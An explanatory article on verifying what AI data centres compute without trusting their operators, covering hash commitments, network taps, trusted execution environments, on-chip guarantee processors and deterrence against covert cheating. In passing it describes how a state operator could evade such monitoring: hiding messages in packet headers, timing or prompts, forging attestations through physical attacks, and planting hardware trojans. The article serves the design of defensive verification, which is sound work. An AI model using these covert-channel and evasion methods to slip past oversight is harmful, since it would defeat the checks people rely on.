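# Verifying AI Computing Without Trusting the Operator: Tracing Forward Passes and Enforcing Approved-Model Lists

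## What does it mean to verify AI computing without trusting the operator?

AI compute verification is a family of proposed methods for checking what a data centre's AI hardware has been running without trusting the hardware's owner. The methods are mainly intended for agreements between rival states to limit AI, where each state would want evidence that the other was complying, without handing over its own models, data or code. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes the ideal as a scheme that shows one actor that another is following agreed rules while keeping the most important secrets of both secure. Researchers have published designs and tested some of the parts, but nobody has yet built a whole system. The most complete published design is Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026),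 a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

States often won't sign an agreement unless they can check each other's compliance. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) give two examples from arms control in *Verification for International AI Governance*. States held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved verification, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations unlikely to threaten their security. Because AI may have high strategic value, Harack and colleagues expect that states may insist on robust checks in any major agreement about it.

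### Models, tokens and forward passes

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model, so developers guard them closely.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A forward pass is one run of input through the model's layers, and it produces a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 500 tokens usually takes about 500 forward passes, and the first also processes the user's prompt.

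Training and inference both consist largely of such passes. In training, the computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Developers of the largest models use thousands of chips for months to do this. Inference means running the finished model with its weights fixed, and it can be done on the same chips.

### Committing to a file and opening it later

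A verifier wants evidence from the moment the computation happens, but that evidence is secret. Cryptographic hashing offers a solution. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated string, and for a secure function nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3.

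Suppose that on a Monday in March an operator logs what a group of servers did, hashes the log, and gives the verifier only the hash, which is called a commitment. In June, the verifier asks about that Monday. The operator produces the log in a secured room, where equipment hashes it again. If the operator has changed the log since March, the new hash won't match the commitment. In Cankaya's design, an operator that has lost the log fails the challenge for that reason alone.

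A commitment hides a file only if nobody can guess its contents. If the file is short or predictable, the verifier could hash every candidate until one matched, so cryptographers first mix in a secret random number. A commitment also proves only that the file has not changed. A false log will still match its commitment, so the verifier has to check the log's accuracy separately.

### Two roles and some sample rules

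The operator is the party that owns and runs the monitored hardware; the technical papers call it the prover. The verifier demands evidence and checks the operator's claims. In an agreement between the United States and China, each state would be the operator of its own data centres and the verifier of the other's. Each would have to accept in its own data centres whatever equipment it demanded in the other's, so both would have reason to want checks that work and leak nothing.

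Cankaya offers a sample list of what such states might agree:

- Developers keep the reasoning of frontier models readable. Many models write out intermediate steps in words, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The rule would discourage designs that reason in internal codes no person can read, and would keep any such system away from high-stakes decisions and from tools that act on the world.
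- Developers report AI systems during and after training. They would commit to every saved version of the weights, to the training data used in between, and to the surrounding software, or scaffold, with which the model runs. At least one independent body would hold the commitments without seeing the contents.
- No system goes into use before it has approval, and this includes use inside the company that made it. Passing a standard set of tests could be the condition.
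- Nobody uses AI for purposes on a banned list, such as covert influence campaigns, fraud and ransom, or helping unapproved users with high-risk work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters.

A fifth item, an AI safety summit held once or twice a year, needs no special checking. Cankaya thinks the other four may need verification that works even against a party determined to cheat, especially if military systems are not exempt.

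A rule can be checked only if following or breaking it leaves evidence. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions, since no observation could settle whether a state had kept them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, likewise covers only rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code. Rules on readable reasoning, reporting and approval fit that description fairly well. The ban on certain uses fits less well, because whether a persuasive paragraph belongs to an influence campaign depends partly on the user's intent.

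### Why totals cannot check these rules

The simplest things to measure about a data centre are totals, such as how many operations went into training a model or how the chips' work was divided between training and inference. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount and allocation of computing among the properties that inspectors could verify now or soon. Totals are enough to verify some agreements, such as a cap on the size of training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, used such a cap as one of their example goals, but acknowledged that it was a stand-in for what states might ideally do, which is approve development based on a documented argument that it is safe. They judged the science too immature to build a verification plan around such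 arguments.

Cankaya argues that totals are little help in checking the four rules above. Two data centres could each have 10,000 chips and spend nine tenths of their time on inference. One might use an approved model to answer customers' questions while the other uses the same model to write posts for thousands of fake accounts. All their totals would be identical, and would still match if the second centre ran an unapproved model of the same size. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) had made the same point about training, arguing that a model meant for social benefit and one meant for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

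Cankaya concludes from this that the system must capture evidence that uniquely identifies each forward pass, so that no two different computations leave the same record. With that evidence, a verifier could in principle check compliance with almost any rule later, including rules nobody had thought of when the data centre did the work. Going from "totals are too coarse" to "record every pass" is a large step, though, and the working paper asks readers whether it is attempting too much. One LessWrong commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* answered "No and Yes", arguing that a near-term defence need not verify a workload conclusively. Totals are also still useful, because if the declared work adds up to much less than the chips could have done, the gap needs explaining.

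### Who might cheat, and how

Cankaya assumes the worst about both parties. The operator may be a government acting together with all the companies in its territory, so a cloud provider cannot be relied on to report independently on its customers or its state. Cankaya also assumes that the operator wants to break the rules in secret and has some of the most advanced hackers in the world. Cankaya regards running an approved model for a banned purpose as the hardest violation to detect, and argues that a system able to catch it could also catch an unapproved model or a secret training run, if the system works by re-running computations to account for the recorded traffic.

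The verifier is an equally capable alliance of government and companies that would like to use inspections to steal the operator's weights, code and training data. The openness that lets a state prove its compliance may also make it less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Cankaya therefore proposes that any evasion should be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter, and that the monitoring equipment should not make the building that houses it less secure.

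It is still an open question which workloads are too small to be worth verifying. Baker and colleagues study only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. This limits the intrusion on ordinary users, but they acknowledge that a frontier model might do harm even at a smaller scale.

### The covert adversary

Against opponents this strong, a system that had to make every breach impossible would probably fail. Cankaya sets a lower goal, using an idea from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) explained that cryptographers had mostly worked with two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest adversary follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may do anything, and protocols that withstand it are often too slow to be practical. Aumann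 and Lindell defined a third kind, the covert adversary, which will cheat in any way it can but does not want to be caught. They thought this fairly described much behaviour in business, politics and diplomacy.

Their definition quantifies the risk with a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If a strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × p. The bound includes p because a party that behaves honestly 99 times in 100 can be caught cheating at most once in 100.

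One of their protocols achieves a high ε with little extra computation. One party sends several scrambled copies of the program that the two have agreed to run. The other party opens all but one to check that they are genuine, then uses the one left unopened. With ℓ copies, a single doctored copy goes undetected only if it is the unopened one, which has a 1 in ℓ chance. The full formula is ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)), where m is the number of random pieces into which the protocol splits each bit of input. Setting both ℓ and m to 3 gives ε = 1/2, and setting both to 10 gives about 9/10. An auditor who opens a random sample of an operator's records relies on the same principle.

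Aumann and Lindell remark that a covert adversary weighs the risk of exposure against the benefit of cheating. Cankaya puts this as a product: cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

If a state values a secret project at 10 units and would lose 100 if exposed, a detection chance above 10% should deter it from cheating. This threshold assumes the state keeps the project's gains even after exposure. If exposure also wiped out those gains, a chance of just over 9% would be enough. Aumann and Lindell draw the same distinction with a bank robber, who has less to fear from being caught if he may keep the money. A state would probably still have its secretly trained model after exposure, so the 10% threshold is safer for planning.

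This condition makes the verifier's task considerably easier, because a covert attacker must stay hidden every time, whereas an open one can try again after every failure. But as Cankaya concedes, an attacker can also rehearse in secret on a replica of the monitoring equipment, then use only the methods that have proved reliable. Getting caught also matters less if other states will not punish a violation, or if the violator can pass it off as a malfunction. And if a state believes that a secret lead in AI would outweigh any punishment others could impose, even certain detection will not deter it.

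### Where the idea came from

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, dates the field to a paper that researchers from industry, universities and think tanks published in 2020, a month before OpenAI released GPT-3. Three years later, Shavit produced an early detailed design, modelled on the inspections that stop civilian nuclear technology from being used in weapons programmes. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, and inspectors would check whether retraining from the transcript would have produced the weights saved by a sample of chips. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up an unregistered stock.

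Shavit's scheme covered large training runs but not inference. Shavit noted that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, so policing inference would mean watching citizens' personal computers. Later surveys had a wider scope. Scher and Thiergart asked, in effect, how the United States and China could check each other, and judged that monitoring all inference was important for many goals but difficult. Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of evidence, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers and spies. Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation but could after about five years of serious effort. They still put more weight on controlling which models people create than how people use them, because they expect agreements about creation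 to be more stable.

Cankaya's working paper covers both creation and use. It builds on *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which proposes network taps that hash everything entering and leaving a data centre.

### Four separate tasks

"Verifying AI computing" covers several jobs that need different tools. Baker and colleagues separate four of them, starting from declarations in which the operator states what its machines did, using technology that protects its secrets. Suppose an operator declares that one group of servers ran an approved model on a certain day to answer questions for a bank's customers.

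Checking the operator's declaration means finding out whether the declared model produced the declared answers when given the declared questions. A dishonest operator might have run a different model and written a false record. Re-running a sample of the work can expose this.

Whether the work was permitted is a separate question, since an operator may honestly declare a violation and hope that nobody notices. Cankaya calls one part of answering it, comparing a deployed system with a list of approved ones, unambiguous and deterministic. Deciding whether the system's outputs are evidence of a banned use takes judgement.

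The verifier needs to find undeclared work on known machines because an operator's declarations could all be true and cover only permitted work, while the same chips run something else at night. To find it, the verifier has to account for the machines' whole capacity, including the hours for which the operator declared nothing.

Finding unknown machines is the remaining task. Records from a monitored building contain no information about a hidden one, so states would need other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory and gathering intelligence.

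A state that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of the four tasks, and will pick the one where it is least likely to get caught. Baker and colleagues therefore infer that the whole regime's chance of detecting cheating is roughly that of its weakest part. This estimate doesn't account for a state that spreads small violations across several tasks, for instance by combining a few unexplained hours in a declared data centre with a few hundred chips in a secret one.

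## What must such a system achieve, and why not rely on trusted chips?

Many kinds of equipment could in principle check a data centre's work, so Cankaya narrows the choice with a list of practical requirements. Most follow from the two states' distrust of each other, or from the possibility that the system will have to be installed quickly.

### The requirements

Confidential data must stay inside the monitored facility. The verifier receives only hashes, and the operator never sends out weights, customers' prompts or training data, even in encrypted form. A rival with an encrypted copy could read it once somebody stole the key or broke the cipher. The monitoring equipment must also withstand attacks by both the data centre's owner and the verifier.

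The equipment has to work with existing AI hardware, because Cankaya wants to install the system within weeks or months and new AI hardware takes years to arrive. This schedule also rules out unproven technology and parts whose makers could not raise output quickly.

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a retrofit that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, that means less than $1 billion, and ideally less than $100 million. These limits are guesses about what is politically acceptable, and Cankaya thinks avoiding a catastrophe would justify paying far more. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) similarly guessed that AI developers would tolerate 1–2% extra in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level backing.

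Software should do the checking wherever possible. Cankaya expects even a sparse random sample to contain millions of workloads a day, far too many for human inspectors, who might also leak what they read.

States must be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware, which is one reason to record every forward pass. Cankaya chose a model's input and output tokens as the main evidence because they carry more meaning than measurements such as power use. Two slightly different computations can produce the same tokens, so the verifier could also require hashes or compressed versions of the model's intermediate results.

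The system must not depend on a single supply chain. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial vendor to resist a foreign government, let alone its own. Several simple devices from different suppliers would therefore do the same job and check one another's results.

Finally, people or sensors have to guard the site. Tamper-evident seals help, but Cankaya does not expect anyone to solve tamper-proofing soon against a state whose full capabilities are unknown. Cameras, sensors or guards of varied backgrounds would watch who enters and which devices they touch, and inspectors would examine random samples of the important parts. Even after an inspection, neither state would rely on a chip it had not made domestically.

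### Where the requirements conflict

Records detailed enough to check compliance with any future rule are also the most sensitive records a data centre holds. If they can reveal that a model helped with a biological weapon, they also contain whatever hospitals, banks and ministries have typed into the same model. Commitments keep the records hidden from the verifier, but the operator has to store the records, or be able to regenerate them exactly, for as long as the verifier may ask about them, and a large store would attract thieves.

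Flexible analysis also makes a system easier to attack, because checking a new rule takes new software, and a device that can run any program can also run a malicious one. Cankaya proposes separating the capture of evidence from its evaluation. The network taps would have fixed circuits and no software. They would recognise the structure of network packets without interpreting the contents, and send out only hashes. Programmable computers would later open and analyse a random sample of the records in an auditing environment, an air-gapped room in the operator's facility.

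This way, the devices exposed to all the traffic can do very little with it, and the versatile machines receive only a sample. Later software can also re-examine old records, so a cheater has to anticipate methods that do not exist yet. The auditing environment remains a serious risk because some of its computers would belong to the verifier and handle the operator's weights. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. But the environment would be small, perhaps three server racks, so it would be easier to guard than a whole data centre.

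Speed and security also conflict inside the auditing environment. Re-running a large model requires powerful AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to check fully. Cankaya would connect each chip to a small, simple computer that supplies the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result. A compromised chip would have to do the computation to pass, because it would have no answer to copy.

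Other conflicts remain. Buying the same device from several suppliers raises the cost and gives inspectors more to examine. Cankaya wants only proven technology, but nobody has yet built the fixed-circuit filter proposed for removing hidden messages from network traffic.

### Trusted execution environments

Another approach is to have the chip itself produce a signed report of what it ran. Some processors can already do part of this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area where software runs without the machine's owner being able to read or alter it. Cloud companies use TEEs to assure customers that even the company itself cannot read their data.

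*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how trusted execution environments (TEEs) work. The processor encrypts the protected memory with a key that no software can read. While the machine starts up, the processor hashes each piece of software that it loads and combines the hashes into a record called a measurement. On request, it signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer has certified as belonging to that chip, producing a report called an attestation. The report should include a random number chosen by the requester, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.

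Suppose two states have agreed on a program that will load only approved models. An inspector asks a server for an attestation, checks the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement it contains with the hash of the agreed program. If they match and the hardware reports the measurement correctly, the server started with that program. The inspector learns this without reading any user's conversations.

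The technology has improved quickly. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's version as an early release that worked on only one server at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version that also encrypts the links between chips. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use TEEs in private AI services, and Gloria Z argues that such commercial demand could pay for much of what treaty verification needs.

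*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE, notes that attestation proves what code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. Settings that the measurement leaves out can also change what a program does. The security firm Trail of Bits found vulnerabilities of this kind when it audited WhatsApp's system.

An attestation also covers only one protected environment, while the same machine could be running another, unreported one. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations per second. If the operator hid 1% of that capacity, it could reach the stricter training limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, 10^24 operations, in about 116 days.

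### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

A TEE can provide evidence about software that ran inside it, but it does not stop the owner from running something else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, FlexHEG, that could prevent this. It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor, which would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out.

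The guarantee processors would issue signed receipts for the work done. If three chips contributed to training a model, their guarantee processors could add up the operations and certify only that the total was below an agreed limit. If anyone tried to break into the enclosure, it would erase the signing key and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

States could also have the guarantee processors block forbidden work. Changing the rules might require signatures from several governments, and a chip might stop working unless its owner installed an update every three months, for example. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses simpler measures that a chip could support separately, such as running only with a valid licence or proving its approximate location.

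On-chip monitoring has two main advantages over network taps. First, a guarantee processor could link work to an individual chip, and perhaps read that chip's memory, whereas a tap around a pod (a group of servers monitored as one unit) records only the traffic that crosses the pod's boundary. Second, on-chip monitoring could enforce rules automatically, whereas taps can only provide evidence of a violation. Petrie and colleagues think automatic enforcement would help against terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. However, a state that can make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing new ones without guarantee processors.

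### Why it is hard to prove a chip honest

Attestation depends on the manufacturer. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new key, could sign a false report without having the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which certify the keys in the main commercial systems, are all American companies. A Chinese inspector in a US data centre would therefore depend on companies that the US government might be able to pressure. Gloria Z considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of TEEs to accept, and thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty.

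Publishing the chip's design would help, but the states would also need to know that the factory had followed it. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers created a hardware trojan, a malicious change hidden in a chip, by altering the tiny amounts of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, which made the trojan almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

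Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to build confidence in a guarantee processor. Inspectors could scan randomly selected chips and compare them with the published design, although this might well miss the kind of trojan that Cankaya describes. The makers could use FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture and whose regular structure may be easier to inspect. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers could also run the same instructions, with a majority vote deciding the result. Voting looks like the most promising option, because the other two processors would outvote a single compromised one. It is also close to Cankaya's proposal, which relies on redundancy because there is no single chip that both sides can trust.

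Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent for trusted chips. According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust for treaty inspections, and have succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. AI chips are vastly more complex than those minimal chips, but a guarantee processor could be much simpler than an AI chip. Gloria Z is also encouraged that some open-source designs for security chips have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks, though outsiders still find it hard to check fabrication.

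### Recent attacks and the replies to them

Commercial TEEs mainly protect against hostile software. *AMD SEV-SNP* assumes that the cloud company might misuse the software that divides up its servers but won't physically attack the running hardware. *PAL*M* (2026), a prototype that attests to properties of AI models, also excludes physical attacks, such as swapping the chips. In an arms-control agreement, however, the suspected party has access to the hardware.

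Several recent attacks exploit physical access. In 2025, researchers used one called TEE.fail to extract secrets from the protected memory of current Intel and AMD systems. SecurityWeek reported that it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which depends on the processor beside them. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* reported that an attacker with control of a server's software and brief physical access could defeat current Intel and AMD protections and, on Intel's system, pass off an untrusted environment as a trusted one. For an inspector, forged attestations are worse than stolen secrets, because they could make a violation look like compliance.

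Other weaknesses can be exploited without opening the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) described research showing that attestation, as commonly used, checks which software is running but not which machine is responding. A user could therefore verify a genuine server but send data to a compromised one.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that physical attacks of that type are outside the protection its chips are meant to provide, and AMD took the same position. When researchers reported that a malicious cloud host could infer secrets by observing shared parts of the processor, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replied that software developers could mitigate the problem by following Intel's guidance. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that physical attacks are harder in a tightly guarded data centre, but acknowledges that removing a major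 root cause would require changing the processor hardware.

These are reasonable answers for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company. In a data centre whose operator is suspected of cheating, the guards would also have to answer to the verifier. Cankaya's system needs such guards too, and if they also protected TEEs, taps would lose much of their advantage against physical attack, though TEEs would still depend on manufacturers. Gloria Z considers the security flaws numerous but fixable, given years of testing, more open designs and some loss of performance.

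### The time it would take

Replacing old chips would also take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG to all leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their usefulness for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started when Petrie and Aarne's report appeared in April 2025, the transition would have finished between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. The report's goal was large-scale deployment by 2027.

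In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to develop the technology only far enough for industry to take over. Petrie and Aarne also consider faster options, including new firmware and TEE-based software. They think the TEE-based software might serve as a stopgap between states, but probably wouldn't be secure against a sophisticated operator with unrestricted physical access. Petrie and colleagues also expect early versions of FlexHEG to need occasional physical inspections, even though the chips were originally meant to enforce the rules without any authority knowing where they were.

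Cankaya recommends that researchers give low priority to building general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rivals can both trust. Each state would instead rely on its own trusted computing base, the small set of hardware and software its security depends on, and the parties' machines would check one another's results. Both sides would still need to trust some shared parts, but these would be simple, such as optical splitters, which have no logic to corrupt.

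In practice the two approaches may overlap. Petrie and Aarne's most promising retrofit would turn a server's network card into the guarantee processor. Traffic to other servers already passes through that card, and owners can replace it with one from another manufacturer, as Amazon does in some of its AI servers. A monitor there would handle some of the same data as a network tap, but it would sit inside the operator's server, and both states would still have to trust its chip.

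## How can a forward pass be tied to a machine and a time?

Neither state can rely on the other's chips to report accurately what they ran, so Cankaya's design gathers evidence from the cables instead. Cankaya claims that this evidence can uniquely identify every forward pass and show which hardware ran it and when. The precision depends on where the cables are tapped and on what the operator records besides the traffic.

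### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, and the data centre sends the request to one pod. A pod used for inference might contain a few hundred AI chips, enough to run a very large model on its own. The chips exchange huge volumes of intermediate results over an internal network, but these stay inside the pod. Prompts, answers, files and engineers' commands travel over a separate, much slower link, often called the frontend, where the verifier puts the tap.

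The prompt enters as a series of packets of data, each with a payload (the content) and headers (addresses and ordering information). The chips process the prompt, and the answer leaves over the same link, often one token at a time. Each token travels in a text wrapper of about 200 bytes that also contains details such as the model's name.

The tap receives this request mixed with other customers' traffic, file transfers and remote logins. It hashes the payloads in groups of packets, without working out where one answer ends and the next begins. It leaves out the headers because they contain arbitrary values that operators rarely keep, and one missing bit would stop the operator from reproducing the hash.

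An optical fibre carries the hashes from the tap to a splitter. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one divides between both. It contains no electronics, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. One branch leads to the verifier and the other to the operator, who computes the same hashes from a separate copy of the traffic. If the two sets match, the operator knows that the verifier was sent nothing but correct hashes. Both parties store the hashes.

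The operator then stores the plaintext, or whatever is needed to regenerate it exactly, and writes a manifest, which is its own account of which computation each range of hashes belongs to. The verifier might learn from a public version only that one range is an answer to a prompt and the next is a file download. A private version, which stays in the facility, can list the tokens and other details needed to repeat the computation.

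The public labels help the verifier choose what to challenge. Without them, the verifier would have to ask for stretches long enough to be sure of including some complete files. Because the labels are unverified claims, the auditing environment reassembles the packets in each challenged stretch and checks whether they contain what the manifest lists.

### How hashes map to answers

A hash rarely corresponds to exactly one answer. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, the tap hashes packets in groups of 150, each packet carries one token, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. If the answers leave one after the other, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The second hash covers the remaining 40 tokens and the next 110 packets. To satisfy a challenge to the first hash, the operator must supply both prompts and both answers,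 and show which tokens were in the group.

Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work to repeat for each challenge. A single hash for a month's traffic would take up almost no space, but checking it would mean repeating the whole month's computation.

Very small groups are also a security risk, because their contents are easy to guess. If each hash covered one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could recover every token from a lookup table. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as a specialised Bitcoin miner could try about 5 × 10^20 possibilities in a month. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each previous one, it could guess sequences of almost seven tokens. They therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each wrapper, or hashing around 100 packets together.

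The operator needs far more storage than the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens a second would send out 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year if every token had its own wrapper. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The operator could make the records much smaller by compressing them, or by storing only the tokens and rebuilding the wrappers.

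Data centres usually remove internet encryption before requests reach the AI servers, so a tap near the servers would receive plaintext. If the internal network is also encrypted, the tap can hash the encrypted traffic while the operator saves the keys for later decryption. The operator cannot save the keys if a trusted execution environment hides them. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, considers such traffic fundamentally difficult to decrypt afterwards, so operators might have to leave the monitored links unencrypted.

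### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues describe a more elaborate tap called the Secure Gateway Device. Some taps only copy the light passing through a fibre, but this device receives every packet and sends it on, so it can also change the traffic. It needs this ability because an operator could hide messages in packet headers or in the timing between packets.

In their main example, the device sits inside the data centre, between the point where internet encryption ends and the internal network that leads to the servers. They also consider dividing its work among many smaller devices, perhaps one per pod. With either arrangement, guards and inspectors have to make sure no cable bypasses a device.

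The device first overwrites header fields that can take almost any value, such as the number from which a connection starts counting its data, because an operator could use them to hide a message. If the new values followed a fixed rule, attackers could predict them and might be able to hijack connections. Random values are safer, but if one party supplied them, that party could hide a message in them.

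The two parties therefore create the random numbers together, using a coin-flip protocol. Each party's hardware picks a number and commits to it. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers. The device combines the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the operator picked 1011 and the verifier picked 0110, the result is 1101. Neither party can steer the result, because each had to choose before learning the other's number. The parties prepare these numbers in bulk to avoid delaying each packet, and the device uses them in strict order. The device also keeps a table of the original values so that replies reach the right place. Both parties can check through splitters that the device used the agreed numbers.

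Next, the device holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them no longer carry information. A separate processor hashes the payloads. The hashes then pass through another re-timing stage, which the operator controls. This stage converts the light into an electrical signal and back, removing anything the verifier's hardware might have encoded in the light or its timing. Since the verifier has no reason to trust the operator's equipment, another splitter returns a copy of the output to the verifier's hardware, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

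Cankaya and colleagues had not built a prototype when they published the design. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, but Cankaya estimates in a research note on taps that the answers from a busy pod of 256 chips would take up about 770. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits per second, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle, but they designed it for a single owner who trusted it.

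### Time

In the research note, the tap itself stamped each hash with the time. Commercial taps already timestamp traffic very precisely, and one product is accurate to 100 trillionths of a second. The German stock exchange uses dozens of such taps to record trading traffic.

The later designs drop these timestamps because they could carry stolen data. If the device reported times to the nanosecond but the operator could check them only to the microsecond, the last three digits could hide about ten bits of stolen data with every hash. Instead, the operator and the verifier each record when a hash arrives, so neither has to rely on the other's clock.

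Buffering makes the timing less precise. Cankaya and colleagues use a buffer of 10 milliseconds as an example and elsewhere mention delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds. They assume a model needs about 30 milliseconds to produce one token. The verifier could therefore place a token's departure to within a single step of the model with a 10-millisecond delay, and to within about three steps with a 100-millisecond delay. Any delay added to the hashes themselves would increase this uncertainty.

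Grouping packets also reduces precision, but only slightly on a busy pod. According to the research note, a pod of 256 chips can produce an estimated 385,000 tokens a second, so a group of 150 single-token packets would fill in about 0.4 milliseconds. If the pod were serving one customer at 33 tokens a second, the same group would take 4.5 seconds to fill. Closing each group after a fixed time would avoid this delay. Putting ten tokens in each wrapper reduces precision more than grouping does on a busy pod, because the first token waits about 270 milliseconds for the tenth.

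Even a perfect timestamp would show only when data crossed the pod's boundary. The operator could finish an answer and hold it for an hour. The prompt's arrival sets an earliest possible time for the forward pass only if the prompt contains something the operator could not have predicted. Otherwise, a customer colluding with the operator could agree on the prompt weeks ahead, and the operator could compute the answer before the prompt arrived.

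### Place

A tap's position determines how precisely the verifier can locate the source of an answer. If the only tap is at the edge of the data centre, the verifier learns only that the answer came from somewhere in the building. One tap per pod can narrow this to a few hundred chips, provided the pod has no other way to communicate.

This attribution works by elimination. The tap records everything that enters and leaves the pod, but it doesn't observe the chips doing the computation. If another pod had produced the answer, the answer would have had to come in through the tap first. However, Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on messages hidden in prompts, so an operator could compute an answer elsewhere, hide it in an innocent-looking prompt to the pod, and release it as the pod's own work. This would free the pod's chips for something else, but the operator would need other computers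 to produce the answers.

Taps on the internal network could locate work more precisely, though not down to single chips. The research note estimates that they would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre, compared with less than 0.01% for taps on its outside links. Within a rack, many AI systems use copper cables, which carry no light for a tap to split, and tapping them would probably require help from the manufacturers. Some of Google's pods contain more than 9,000 chips, so a tap at the edge of one would reveal little about where in the pod a computation ran.

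A large model's forward pass should usually be traced to a group of chips rather than a single chip, because many chips often share the work. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose published figures the research note uses, spread the stage that produces answers over 18 servers. With eight chips in each server, 144 chips would contribute to a single answer.

Rounding errors offer another clue about the hardware. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and different types of chip use different orders. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that these differences can reveal the type of chip and much about the software. For example, updating Nvidia's software to a later version changed a model's internal values by 1–5%.

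But rounding cannot reveal which individual chip did the work. Cankaya ran the same computation on Nvidia A100 chips rented from two companies and got results identical to the last bit, as expected for chips with the same arithmetic circuits. Rounding may not even show how many chips took part. When Cankaya ran a model on one A100, or split its layers across two or four, the output stayed the same. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, likewise treat rounding as a signature of a chip type, and accept that it cannot stop an operator from moving work to another chip of the same type.

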